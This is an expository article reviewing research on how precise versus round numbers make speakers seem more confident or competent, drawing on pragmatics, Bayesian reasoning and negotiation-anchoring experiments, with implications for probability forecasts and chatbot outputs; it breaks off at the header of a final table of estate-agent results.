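# How Precise Numbers Signal Confidence and Expertise, and What That Means for AI Forecasts

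## What counts as a precise number, and what it might signal

In many experiments, people think a speaker is more certain or better informed when the speaker gives a precise number, such as $4,885, than when the speaker gives a round one, such as $5,000. Precise numbers also influence people's own judgments more. Psychologists, linguists and marketing researchers have studied this precision effect mostly with prices, durations and counts. It is also relevant to forecasting, because anyone who gives a probability or date for a future event, such as the arrival of advanced AI, must choose how precise to be.

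Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of war between two countries in the coming year at 37 percent. Writing 40 percent instead would change few decisions, but it might change how a reader sees her. The reader might assume that a forecaster who wrote 37 had built a model, or had weighed the evidence finely enough to tell 37 from 36 and 38, and that one who wrote 40 was making an informed guess. But she may have reached 37 by averaging two hunches, 30 and 44, while a colleague who wrote 40 spent a month on a model that returned 39.8. Experiments on audiences can show whether people treat precise numbers as a sign of knowledge, but not whether forecasters who give precise numbers really do know more. Testing that requires forecasters' records on questions whose outcomes are now known.

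### Precise numbers, round numbers and custom

A precise number, such as 37 or $4,885, has more digits than custom requires. A round number, such as 40 or $5,000, ends in zeros or falls on a customary step. Significant figures are the digits that carry information about a number's size. Both 0.38 and 0.0038 have two, because the leading zeros only fix the place of the decimal point. Zeros at the end are ambiguous. A forecaster's 40 has two significant figures if she rounds to the nearest whole number, but only one if she rounds to the nearest ten, in which case it covers everything from 35 to 45. Her 37, rounded to the nearest whole number, covers 36.5 to 37.5, a range one tenth as wide.

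A number can be round without ending in a zero. The linguist Manfred Krifka describes a road sign near Zurich airport that announces a stop sign 103 metres ahead. Visitors find it comically exact, though they would not notice 100 metres, which has just as many digits. Krifka explains in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* that speakers measure on coarser or finer scales, and that listeners assume the coarsest scale on which the number appears. If someone says a house was built in twelve months, listeners understand that it took about a year, but they take "eleven months" to mean eleven. "Forty-five minutes" is looser than "forty minutes", although it ends in a five, because 45 is on the scale of quarter-hours and 40 is not. For the same reason, 15 minutes is a round number and 17 a precise one.

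Which numbers people treat as round also depends on their language. Danish builds its number words on twenties, so its words for 40 and 60 are simpler than its word for 50, while Norwegian, a close relative, counts in tens. Krifka found the word for 50 about 81,000 times on Norwegian web pages in 2005, against 39,000 for 40 and 19,000 for 60. On Danish pages, 50 was the rarest of the three, with 15,500 uses against 26,800 for 40 and 36,400 for 60. Web counts are indirect evidence, but there is no obvious reason for Danes to encounter groups of fifty less often than Norwegians do. More likely, they use a different number when they want an approximate one.

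Roundness also comes in degrees. *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* (Katzir and Ariel, 2026) gives the usual definition for a culture that counts in tens: a number is rounder the more ways it can be written as a single-digit multiple of a power of ten, or of 2, 2.5 or 5 times a power of ten. By that rule, 40 can be written in three ways (4 × 10, 2 × 20 and 8 × 5), 35 in one (7 × 5) and 37 in none. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, notes that speakers treat percentages that are multiples of five as round, so a 65 percent chance of rain is often an approximation, whereas 52 percent implies precision. Calling 52 "50" is usually acceptable, but calling 50 "52" can seem misleading.

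### What listeners take from the choice

A point estimate is a single number given as a best guess, without a range. Listeners infer a range around it, and the width of that range depends on how the speaker expresses the number. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) told 90 students that a construction project would last "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The two dates were an average of 140 days apart for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

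That experiment varied the unit, though, and using a finer unit is not quite the same as adding a digit. In a companion study, 267 people judged how long a car repair might take. They gave a window of 24.8 days around "1 month", 20.6 days around "30 days" and 20.3 days around "31 days". Switching from months to days narrowed the window, but using 31 instead of the round 30 made almost no difference. The source also mattered. Readers expected any delay to be shorter when a chief research officer promised a new car in "104 weeks" than when he promised it in "2 years", but the wording made no reliable difference when the same news was a rumour from a car fans' website.

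These results fit a common idea in the philosophy of language, that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much detail as she can vouch for and no more. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) apply this idea to numbers and conclude that a precise number is appropriate only when the speaker's knowledge warrants it and the precision is useful for the listener's task. False precision violates the first condition because the speaker states more digits than her knowledge supports. For example, someone can introduce false precision just by converting "about 100 miles" to "160.9 kilometres".

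Listeners do not necessarily hear a round number as vague. Katzir and Ariel tested this with sentences such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl". Their participants knew that speakers round, and were more willing to accept a round number than a precise one as a reasonable description of a slightly different count. Yet when other participants had to say what the speaker meant, only about 10 percent accepted a range such as "27–33 marbles" as a paraphrase of a number without "about", and the results were similar for round and precise numbers. When the sentence included "about", acceptance of the range was 86 percent overall. For numbers without "about", 37 percent accepted the looser paraphrase "close to 30", again with no clear difference between round and precise numbers. The marbles can be counted, and the sentences came without any context, so the finding may not carry over to a forecast,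 where everyone knows that the number is a judgment. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a reader who sees 40 percent thinks "somewhere between 35 and 45".

Speakers often round even when they know the exact figure. For *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber had an experimenter ask strangers in France for the time. Among science students in Paris, an estimated 97 percent of those with analogue watches rounded to a multiple of five minutes. So did 57 percent of those with digital watches, who could have read the exact minute off the display with less effort. In a second experiment, at a shopping centre in Lille, the share who rounded fell from 94 to 49 percent when the experimenter held up a watch and explained that it was going wrong. People who had the exact time gave it when it seemed useful and otherwise rounded to make the answer easier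 for the listener. A forecaster who writes 40 percent may likewise have rounded from 37.

The precision of a number also affects what people think of the speaker's character. Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, showed 810 Americans a cartoon in which someone describes a journey that used to take 21 minutes and now takes 49. Other versions had "twenty" and "fifty", or "around twenty" and "about fifty". Each participant saw one version and rated the speaker on seven-point scales. The researchers combined these ratings into three averages.

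| Traits rated | 49 minutes | 50 minutes | About 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent, articulate, confident, trustworthy | 5.16 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| Friendly, likable, cool, laid-back | 4.15 | 4.60 | 4.84 |
| Pedantic, uptight | 3.85 | 3.59 | 3.49 |

The precise speaker seemed more competent than the one who said "about", but also colder and fussier. Compared with a speaker who gave a plain round number, the precise speaker's advantage in apparent competence was too small to distinguish from zero, except in a scene where the speaker was trying to persuade someone. There, the average ratings were 5.23 for the precise speaker and 4.98 for the round one. The word "about" therefore hurt apparent competence more than the round number itself did, which comparing only 37 with 40 would not show.

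### Precision, accuracy, probability and confidence

A number's precision is how finely the speaker states it, and its accuracy is how close it is to the truth. If one guide gives the height of Everest as 7,213.4 metres and another says "about 9,000", the second figure is less precise but much more accurate. People sometimes prefer the more precise estimate even when it is less accurate. Zhang and Schwarz cite a 1995 experiment by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster on a quantity whose true value was $22.5 billion. Four in five participants preferred the estimate "$18–20 billion", which misses that value, to "$20–40 billion", which contains it.

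Probabilities pose a further difficulty, because a single outcome cannot show whether a 37 percent chance of war was accurate. The forecast is compatible with war breaking out or not. It takes many forecasts to show whether events that someone gives about a 40 percent chance happen about 40 percent of the time.

The probability of an event is also different from the speaker's confidence in that probability. A person who has counted exactly 37 red balls in an urn of 100 knows that the chance of drawing a red ball is 37 percent, and no newspaper article or expert opinion will change her estimate. A forecaster might also guess that the chance of war is 37 percent, but she might go to 30 after a conciliatory speech or to 50 after a border incident, and she would probably admit that a sensible colleague could say 25. Both people assign the same probability, but the forecaster is much less confident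 in her estimate.

In everyday talk, "I'm confident" can mean either that the event is likely or that the estimate is sound. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads doesn't know how it will land but has almost no doubt about the 50 percent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, use a coin to separate three things a person may be unsure of. She may not know the fact, such as whether a coin under her hand shows heads. She may doubt the number, since a coin that starts heads-up lands that way about 51 percent of the time. Or she may doubt the whole model, if she suspects that the stranger who gave her the coin is a trickster and it has two heads. They also distinguish direct uncertainty, about the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence and science behind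 it. A forecast of war involves all of these, but 37 percent on its own expresses only uncertainty about whether the war will happen.

A small change to the urn example shows how the number of digits in an estimate should depend on how much the estimator knows. Suppose nobody has counted the balls, and someone draws one at a time, notes its colour and puts it back. After *n* draws with a share *p* of reds, the standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Four reds in ten draws give an estimate of 40 percent with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so even the first digit is doubtful. With 370 reds in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 37 percent and the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the second digit starts to be informative.

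A forecaster who gives a 37% chance of war in the coming year can't repeat the year many times to test that number, so the evidence that the second digit means anything has to come from her record on many other questions. Even without such a record, she isn't necessarily guilty of false precision, because she may mean 37% only as the middle of a wide range and see no reason to round it to 40% for appearances. Whether the number is honest or misleading depends partly on what her readers take the digits to mean.

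### Terms used in the experiments

Much of the evidence comes from bargaining, where the opening price serves as an anchor, a number that a person sees before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment towards it. Adjustment is the move away from the anchor, so a buyer who sees $5,000 and offers $4,200 has adjusted by $800. To learn why a precise price works better, researchers often test for mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. A precise price might make the seller seem competent, which might then raise the buyer's offer. Experimenters usually randomize whether the price is precise but only measure how competent the seller seems, so a successful test supports the causal explanation without proving it.

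The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the typical spread of scores within them. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the cartoon study of Beltrama and colleagues, *d* for the difference in apparent ability is about 0.3 between "49 minutes" and "about 50 minutes", and just over 0.1 between "49 minutes" and a plain "50 minutes".

Preregistration means that researchers record their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data, which stops them from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. A replication repeats an earlier experiment with new participants, using either the original materials or altered ones. One failure to replicate may come from a small sample or a different setting, but several failures in large studies are much harder to explain away.

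## Why listeners might infer knowledge from digits: the competing theories

The British philosopher Paul Grice proposed that a cooperative speaker gives as much detail as she can vouch for, and no more. His idea suggests one explanation of the precision effect, which is that listeners reason, usually without noticing, about why a speaker chose her number. Psychologists who study prices have a rival explanation, in which a precise number makes listeners adjust from it in smaller steps, without any such reasoning.

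### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that people in a conversation usually share some purpose and expect each other's remarks to serve it. He calls this the cooperative principle, and sorts the rules that follow from it, which he calls maxims, into four groups:

- Quantity: say as much as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
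- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

People often break these rules, but listeners assume that a speaker is broadly following them. When a remark seems to break one, listeners look for an explanation that would make it cooperative. Grice called what they infer in this way, beyond the literal meaning, an implicature.

In one of Grice's examples, two friends are planning a holiday in France, and both know that one of them would like to visit someone called C if it is not too far out of the way. She asks where C lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." He knows that she needs a more precise answer. If he is cooperating, the only explanation is that he could not give one without going beyond his evidence, so she concludes that he doesn't know which town C lives in.

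Grice does not discuss digits, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose a forecaster says that the chance of war is 37 percent. A reader might reason as follows:

1. She could have said 40, which is shorter and would serve most purposes as well.
2. I have no reason to think that she is being uncooperative.
3. By the maxim of quality, she must have adequate evidence for 37, and not only for something near 40.
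4. By the maxims of quantity and relation, she must think the difference between 37 and 40 worth reporting.
5. She knows that I can work this out, and she has not added "roughly" or anything else to stop me.
6. So she has evidence fine enough to separate 37 from 40.

The inference to knowledge depends mainly on step 3. Step 4 can lead to a conclusion unrelated to the speaker. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 45 people about two reports of a marathon's winning time, 2 hours 48 minutes and 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Eighty-two percent said the second report was more likely to convey that the runner-up finished close behind. Presumably they thought nobody would mention hundredths of a second unless the race was tight.

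A round number is weaker evidence of ignorance than the missing town name in the French example. Both friends there know that the name matters, so ignorance is the only good explanation for leaving it out. A forecaster who says 40 may have no finer estimate, or she may have one and think that three points make no difference, like the Parisians with digital watches who rounded the time for a stranger. Listeners should take her 40 as a sign of ignorance only where a finer figure would obviously be useful.

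Grice also describes several ways such inferences go wrong. A speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, and false precision does this by breaking the maxim of quality. A speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding a clause, as a forecaster does by writing "my model gives 37, but I wouldn't defend the 7". Finally, too much detail can make a speaker seem less certain, as when he answers a simple question by insisting that he is certain and reciting all his evidence.

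Sellers, lobbyists and some forecasters have reasons to appear better informed than they are, and listeners know it. Ulmer and colleagues describe how people weigh the reliability of the source and the plausibility of the claim to avoid being misled. A listener who does this will not take every extra digit as a sign of more evidence.

### Round numbers as approximations

Linguists have mostly asked the narrower question of what a number means when the speaker is not being exact. Suppose someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock, when she arrived fifteen seconds later. Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, argues that the statement is strictly false but close enough to the truth for practical purposes. He describes the literal value as surrounded by a halo of values that differ from it only in ways that don't matter in the context. The size of the halo depends on how much precision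 the situation requires. "The townspeople are asleep" allows for a few insomniacs, but "the subjects are asleep" does not if one person being awake would ruin a sleep experiment.

Words such as "exactly" shrink the halo. Lasersohn adds that people who could tell the time only from the position of the sun would not normally say "exactly three o'clock", even if three was their best estimate. They would need a precise enough way of measuring time to justify the word. By the same logic, a forecaster would need more than a best guess of 37 to justify saying 37.

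Lauer, in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, gives the example of someone who knows there were 489 people at a rally but reports five hundred. According to *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* (2019), listeners read a number loosely when that makes it relevant to the question under discussion. If the question is whether the rally was large, the speaker can answer it as well with "five hundred" as with "489".

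Krifka gives a short argument for why 38 sounds exact and 40 does not. Suppose a speaker reports a whole number between 1 and 100, and the listener gives each value a probability of 0.01 and thinks the speaker is equally likely to be exact or approximate. If she says "thirty-eight" as an approximation, she could just as well have said "thirty-seven", "thirty-nine" or "forty", and she would have chosen "forty" because it is the shortest. So she must mean exactly 38. If she says "forty", the exact reading requires the true value to be 40, which has a probability of 0.01. The approximate reading allows anything from 36 to 44, which has a probability of 0.08 by Krifka's count, or 0.09 with both ends included, so the listener does better to assume that she is approximating.

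This argument concerns only what the speaker means. To infer what she knows, the listener also needs Grice's maxim of quality, by which someone who means exactly 38 ought to have evidence for exactly 38. The half of the argument about round numbers also fits the experiments less well, since Katzir and Ariel's participants mostly refused to paraphrase a plain "30" as a range.

Krifka himself points out that prices raise a further problem. Someone who offers a car for a thousand euros will not accept less from a buyer who argues that round numbers are approximate. The asking price is exact even though it is round. So if buyers bargain harder against a round price than a precise one, they may be unsure whether the seller knows what the car is worth, since they probably understand what she is asking.

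### The trade-off between accuracy and informativeness

A forecaster who is unsure about next year's inflation could say 5 percent, 4 to 6 percent, or 2 to 20 percent. The widest range is the most likely to be right but the least useful. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and suggests that listeners care about both.

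In a follow-up, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) measure a speaker's error relative to the precision she claimed. If *t* is the true value, *m* the middle of her range and *g* its width, the size of the normalized error is |*t* − *m*|/*g*. For example, the United Nations had 159 members in 1987. The middle of the range 120–140 misses by 29 and the range is 20 wide, so the normalized error is about 1.5. The middle of the range 130–132 misses by 28, but the range is only 2 wide, so the normalized error is 14.

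A speaker can always reduce this error by widening her range, but listeners dislike wide ranges, as the 1995 experiment with the $22.5 billion quantity showed. Likewise, 90 percent of participants preferred "140–150" to "50–300" as an estimate of the number of UN members, although they knew the true figure.

Listeners therefore give speakers a reason to be more precise than their knowledge supports. Yaniv and Foster add that speakers are rewarded for being informative sooner than for being accurate, because an audience can tell at once whether a forecast is informative but has to wait to find out whether it is accurate. Even waiting hardly helps when the forecast is the probability of a single event, so the penalty that might discourage false precision is weakest for such forecasts.

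Yaniv and Foster's experiments show how much accuracy people give up. Three groups of about 44 people each answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. One group chose how finely to answer, and their ranges contained the truth 55 percent of the time. Another group was asked for ranges they were 95 percent sure of, but these contained the truth only 43 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, the typical member of that group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide.

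Psychologists usually attribute narrow guesses to overconfidence, but Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that such guesses need not show overconfidence, because a good guess has to be informative as well as likely. When asked who will win the Republican nomination, someone may say "Trump" even though she knows that "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right. If they are right, listeners who take a narrow answer as a sign of great confidence are misreading it.

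Precision still carried some information in Yaniv and Foster's experiments. Within each person's answers, wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, with average correlations of 0.71 to 0.82. Part of this probably comes from the questions, since people tend to give wider ranges and make larger errors when estimating a mountain's height in feet than when estimating the date of an invention. The correlations also compare answers from the same person, so they don't show whether a more precise forecaster knows more than a less precise one, which is what a reader choosing between the two needs to know. If someone is precise about everything, their precision would give the reader no clue to how much they know.

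There is some evidence that people give precise answers even without much knowledge. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) describes experiments in which people could make their answers as coarse as they liked. They still often gave answers finer than their confidence warranted, particularly when they knew little. Letting them answer "don't know" meant they no longer had to choose between being informative and being sure.

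### The inference as Bayes' rule

How much a listener should learn from a precise number depends on how often informed and uninformed speakers use one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let *I* stand for an informed speaker, *U* for an uninformed one and *D* for a figure that is not a multiple of 5. Then:

P(*I* given *D*) = P(*I*) × P(*D* given *I*) / [P(*I*) × P(*D* given *I*) + P(*U*) × P(*D* given *U*)]

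Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 speakers are informed, and that 80% of the informed and 20% of the uninformed give a figure that is not a multiple of 5. Such figures then come from 40 informed speakers and 10 uninformed ones, so a listener who hears 37 should raise the probability that the speaker is informed from 50% to 80%. Multiples of 5 come from 10 informed speakers and 40 uninformed ones, so a listener who hears 40 should lower that probability to 20%.

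Now suppose that the uninformed learn to give precise figures like 37 just as often, 80 percent of the time. Then 40 speakers in each group do so, and the chance that any one of them is informed is 40/80, the same 0.5 that the listener started with. The listener learns nothing about the speaker's knowledge from hearing a precise number like 37 or a round one like 40. Other inputs give results between these two cases, or reverse the inference so that a precise number suggests the speaker is uninformed.

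| Speakers who are informed | Informed who use a precise figure | Uninformed who use one | Chance of "informed" after a precise figure | After a round figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 54% |

An informed speaker who never rounds would give a figure that is not a multiple of 5 about 80 percent of the time by chance, because 80 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are not multiples of 5. But many informed speakers do round. If they round half the time, as in the fourth row of the table, a round figure lowers a listener's confidence in the speaker much less.

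In the fifth row, the listener starts out thinking that only one speaker in ten is informed, as someone might about forecasts of a war decades away. A precise figure triples the chance that the speaker is informed but still leaves it below a third. In the last row, informed people rarely use precise figures, perhaps because they know that the evidence cannot support them, so a precise figure is a sign that the speaker is uninformed.

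Precise numbers can make a speaker seem studious, but listeners' impressions of a speaker can also affect how precisely they interpret a number. In *(Im)precise personae*, Beltrama and Schwarz (2024) showed people cartoon characters who used numbers in sentences such as "The price is $200", and asked them to pick the picture that matched. Some characters looked nerdy, with glasses, neat clothes and serious faces, while others looked relaxed. People interpreted the same number more precisely when a nerdy character said it. Readers may similarly take a round 40 from a forecaster with a reputation for care as an exact estimate that happened to be round.

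### Competence or smaller steps

*The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) compares two more specific accounts of the precision effect from research on bargaining. According to the attribution-of-competence account, a precise number works by making its source seem knowledgeable. This account builds on Grice, and the Bayesian example is a simple version of it. For example, a buyer who sees a used car priced at $4,885 assumes that the seller has looked into its value, treats the price as better evidence of that value, and makes an offer closer to the price.

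The scale-granularity account explains the effect of precise numbers without assuming that buyers hold any beliefs about the seller. Janiszewski and Uy proposed it in 2008, when their experiments found that people adjusted less from precise anchors than from round ones. It builds on an older theory in which people start at the anchor and move away from it in steps. A round anchor brings to mind a coarse scale with large steps, while a precise anchor brings to mind a fine scale with small ones. In Loschelder and colleagues' example, a car price of $28,000 might lead a buyer to think in steps of $500 or $1,000, and a price of $27,750 in steps of $50 or $250.

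Suppose two buyers each move down five steps. One starts at $5,000, moves in steps of $100 and offers $4,500. The other starts at $4,885, moves in steps of $20 and offers $4,785. The second buyer has moved a fifth as far as the first, regardless of what she thinks of the seller.

The account works only if people don't make up for smaller steps by taking more of them. If both buyers kept going until they fell below a price that seemed reasonable, such as $4,570, the first would stop at $4,500 and the second at $4,565, a difference of less than one of the larger steps. So the account predicts a substantial effect only if people stop after a certain number of steps, or for some other reason that does not depend on the price they have reached.

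Zhang and Schwarz point out that both kinds of explanation could be true at once, and that both fit the marathon example. A listener might think the hundredths of a second must matter, or might picture the race on a finer scale, so that "a bit behind" means a few seconds instead of a few minutes.

The scale-granularity account cannot explain an effect of precise numbers on how confident or competent a speaker seems, because people making those ratings aren't adjusting away from any number, so the size of their steps is irrelevant. Such an effect requires some inference about the speaker. But even if people make that inference, it may not be what changes their offers. To distinguish the two explanations, Loschelder and colleagues measured how competent the seller seemed and counted the non-zero digits in each counteroffer, reasoning that someone thinking on a finer scale should reply with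 a more precise number.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories come apart most clearly in three situations.

| Situation | Conversational inference | Attribution of competence | Scale granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer produces the number | No precision effect, because nobody chose the digits in order to tell the listener something | Little or no effect, unless people credit the program or its makers with competence | The same effect as with a human source |
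| The listener is an expert | The effect depends on whether she thinks the speaker could know the answer that finely | Influence rises with moderate precision and falls when the precision seems foolish, unless the speaker gives a good reason for it | More digits mean smaller adjustments, for experts and amateurs alike |
| The digits are irrelevant to the task | No precision effect | Unclear: needless digits might seem knowledgeable or merely fussy | The same effect as with relevant digits |

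Zhang and Schwarz found no precision effect when a computer program had supposedly calculated the price, which counts against scale granularity as the sole explanation. But their program only averaged prices from several shops, while a chatbot that answers in sentences is more like a speaker. Ulmer and colleagues warn that numbers from machines can imply unwarranted precision. Conversational theory would predict a stronger effect the more people treat the chatbot as choosing its words.

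The prediction about experts follows from the last row of the Bayesian table. Estate agents and jewellers have presumably learned that sellers seldom open with a price stated to the cent, so a seller who does may seem inexperienced. Loschelder and colleagues report this pattern but doubt it would appear everywhere. In stock trading, where very precise prices are normal, an expert would have no reason to think less of someone who used one.

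Zhang and Schwarz tested the effect of irrelevant digits with a basketball ranking. They told people that the player in fifth place made either 50 percent or 50.2 percent of his shots, and asked them to guess the figure for the player in eighth place or in 108th. A tenth of a point might matter between fifth and eighth, but it can hardly matter between fifth and 108th. The extra digit affected guesses only about the eighth player, as conversational theory predicts. Scale granularity could also explain this result if people do not bother to form a fine scale when the digits seem uninformative, a possibility that Zhang and Schwarz raise. But then people must first judge whether the digits are relevant, and the scale-granularity account was supposed to explain the effect without that kind of reasoning.

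## Negotiation experiments with round and precise opening offers

Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, based the scale-granularity account on experiments in which people guessed costs from price tags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Pricing and the brain* describes one scenario, in which participants imagined buying a plasma television from a shop with a reputation for competitive pricing. Each participant saw a retail price of $4,988, $5,000 or $5,012 and guessed what the shop had paid for the television. Those who saw $5,000 guessed a much lower cost than the rest. The small difference in price cannot explain this result, because one precise price was below $5,000 and the other was above it.

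The first experiments were small, with 43, 85 and 45 students, according to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018), an online review of the paper's statistics, but the effect in each was much too large to put down to chance. In the third, some participants also received information that made the round price more credible, and they still moved further from it than others did from a precise price. If precise prices work by seeming better founded, we would expect this information to close the gap, though it may just have been less persuasive than the digits.

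Janiszewski and Uy also tested the idea of mental steps more directly. If people take *n* steps, and each step is *a* dollars from a round price and a smaller *b* dollars from a precise one, the two adjustments differ by *n*(*a* − *b*). Getting people to take more steps should therefore widen the gap. In an experiment with 59 participants, one version of the television scenario included a hint that the cost was only slightly below $5,000, and the other did not. On a standardized scale, the gap between round and precise prices was 0.53 with the hint and 1.02 without it, roughly as expected if people took twice as many steps without the hint. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047) in a second version of the experiment with 149 participants, and a later replication found the precision effect but not the widening gap.

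Thorsteinson (2021), in *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic*, reports that 73 percent of Janiszewski and Uy's participants gave a round guess after a round price, against 49 percent after the lower precise price and 46 percent after the higher one. A finer mental scale would produce this pattern, but people might also have matched the style of the question, assuming that someone who mentions $4,988 wants an equally detailed answer.

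Janiszewski and Uy compared asking and sale prices for 12,581 homes in Florida. Sellers who asked for a precise price, such as $499,500, got closer to it than sellers who asked for a round one, such as $500,000. However, the sellers chose their own prices, and those who chose precise ones may have known more about what their homes were worth.

### Buyers and sellers

Opening offers strongly influence deals, even though the person who names the price has an obvious reason to mislead. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants and found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the final agreement. First offers mattered less when the parties had several issues to settle, but the main experiments on precise offers concern a single price or salary.

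Most people open with a round number. *Precise offers are potent anchors* (Mason, Lee and colleagues, 2013) looked at 356 opening offers that executives and business students made in class exercises. Forty-eight percent had one significant figure, 49 percent had two, and nobody specified an amount to the dollar. The paper also looked at 1,511 asking prices from the property website Zillow. Of the prices between $100,000 and $1 million, 71 percent ended in at least three zeros. Fewer than 2 percent of all sellers gave a price to the dollar.

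Mason and colleagues first ran four experiments with imaginary negotiations to see how people respond to less common offers. In the first, participants imagined being tourists in Istanbul's Grand Bazaar, where a shopkeeper asked $20, $19 or $21 for a set of bangles. They then made a counteroffer, and the researchers measured how far it was from the opening price.

| Scenario | Participants | Round offer | Precise offers | Average adjustment from round offer | Average adjustment from precise offers |
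|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying bangles | 280 online | $20 | $19 or $21 | $9.54 | $8.17 |
| Buying coffee for a hotel, per pound | 257 online | $10 | $9 or $11 | $2.56 | $1.97 |
| Buying coffee, per pound | 85 managers and business students | $10.00 | $9.85 or $10.15 | $4.36 | $3.49 |
| Selling a used textbook | 247 online | $20.00 | $19.85 or $20.15 | $10.56 | $7.79 |

Adjustments from precise offers were 14 to 26 percent smaller than those from round offers. For the bangles, this outweighed a lower asking price. A buyer who made the average adjustment would offer $10.46 after hearing $20, but about $10.83 after hearing $19.

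The textbook result is the largest of the four, but it should be treated with caution. The researchers excluded 99 people who typed in the wrong price when asked what they had seen, and a price such as $19.85 is harder to remember than $20.00. The published statistics imply that 139 of the remaining 247 people, or 56 percent, had seen a precise offer, compared with the 67 percent expected if people had been assigned equally to the three prices. The people left in the precise groups may therefore have been unusually attentive to the price.

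### The live negotiations

Mason and colleagues then had 130 pairs of managers, business students and undergraduates bargain over a used Honda Accord. Buyers could pay up to $13,500, and sellers could accept no less than $12,500. Buyers made the first offer in 74 pairs. Of these buyers, 38 had instructions to avoid round figures and 36 did not.

| Average amount | No instruction (round offers) | Instruction to be precise |
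|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening offer | $10,055 | $10,679 |
| Seller's counteroffer | $14,367 | $13,891 |
| Final price | $13,022 | $12,932 |

Sellers countered at $4,235 above a round opening offer and $3,197 above a precise one. The final price was $2,963 above a round opening offer and $2,256 above a precise one. Both differences were statistically significant, with effect sizes of about half a standard deviation.

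But precise buyers paid only $90 less on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Their final prices were closer to their opening offers mainly because they had opened about $620 higher than the others, nearer to where most deals ended up. The difference in opening offers could also be chance (p = 0.086), but *How and Why Precise Anchors Distinctly Affect Anchor Recipients and Senders* (Loschelder, Friese and Trötschel, 2017) found the same tendency in three further experiments. People who made more precise offers opened less ambitiously, which would offset some of the benefit of precision.

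### Whether precise bidders seem better informed

In their last experiment, Mason and colleagues asked 238 people online to imagine selling a used car. In the scenario, a young man emailed an offer of $2,000, $1,865 or $2,135, and participants replied with a counteroffer. They also rated, on nine-point scales, whether he had thought about the car's worth, researched it and had good reasons for his price.

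Participants thought the young man was better informed when his offer was precise, and those who thought so made counteroffers closer to his. Precision still affected counteroffers after the researchers accounted for these ratings, but the effect was smaller, so perceived knowledge explained only part of it. The rest could come from smaller mental steps, or from impressions that the five questions did not measure, such as a sense that he would not change his offer.

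Sellers in Mason and colleagues' experiment asked for a smaller increase after a precise offer than after a round one. This helps rule out the idea that precise prices work because they feel smaller than round ones. A price that feels smaller might make a buyer more willing to pay, but it should make a seller ask for a bigger increase.

Loschelder, Stuppi and Trötschel (2014), in *€14,875?!*, found that offers with more precise digits were stronger anchors. An offer of €125 had more effect than €120, and €121.63 had more effect still. They proposed that precise offers seem more plausible, which strengthens the anchor whether a seller opens high or a buyer opens low.

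Medical Xpress' *$384,961.42 for a house?* (2016) quotes one of these researchers, David Loschelder, on renting a bicycle for four weeks as a graduate student. The owner asked for €34.50, and the precise figure made the owner seem so competent that Loschelder did not haggle.

### Professionals and too many digits

Loschelder and colleagues counted 49 studies of precise anchors published by March 2016. All of them found that greater precision made an anchor stronger, but nearly all the participants were amateurs. The researchers ran five experiments with 1,320 people in total to test whether professionals react the same way.

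The first compared 230 amateurs with 223 German estate agents, who had an average of 17 years' experience. Everyone saw the same photographs, floor plans and description of a house, but the asking price they saw varied from two to eight precise digits. The two-digit price was €980,000. At each higher level of precision, half the participants saw a price slightly below €980,000 and half saw one slightly above, such as €978,781.63 or €981,218.37. Participants then made a counteroffer and stated the most they would pay.

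For amateurs, a straight line fitted the results well. Each extra digit raised the most they would pay by about €29,500. For estate agents, a straight line was almost flat, but a curve fitted better. If *x* is the number of precise digits, the curve for the agents' maximum price, in thousands of euros, is:

481.03 + 101.30*x* − 10.55*x*²

The curve peaks where its slope, 101.30 − 2 × 10.55*x*, is zero. This gives *x* = 101.30/21.10, or about 4.8 digits. The published coefficients give the following maximum prices for each group.

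| Precise digits | Example of asking price | Amateurs | Estate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
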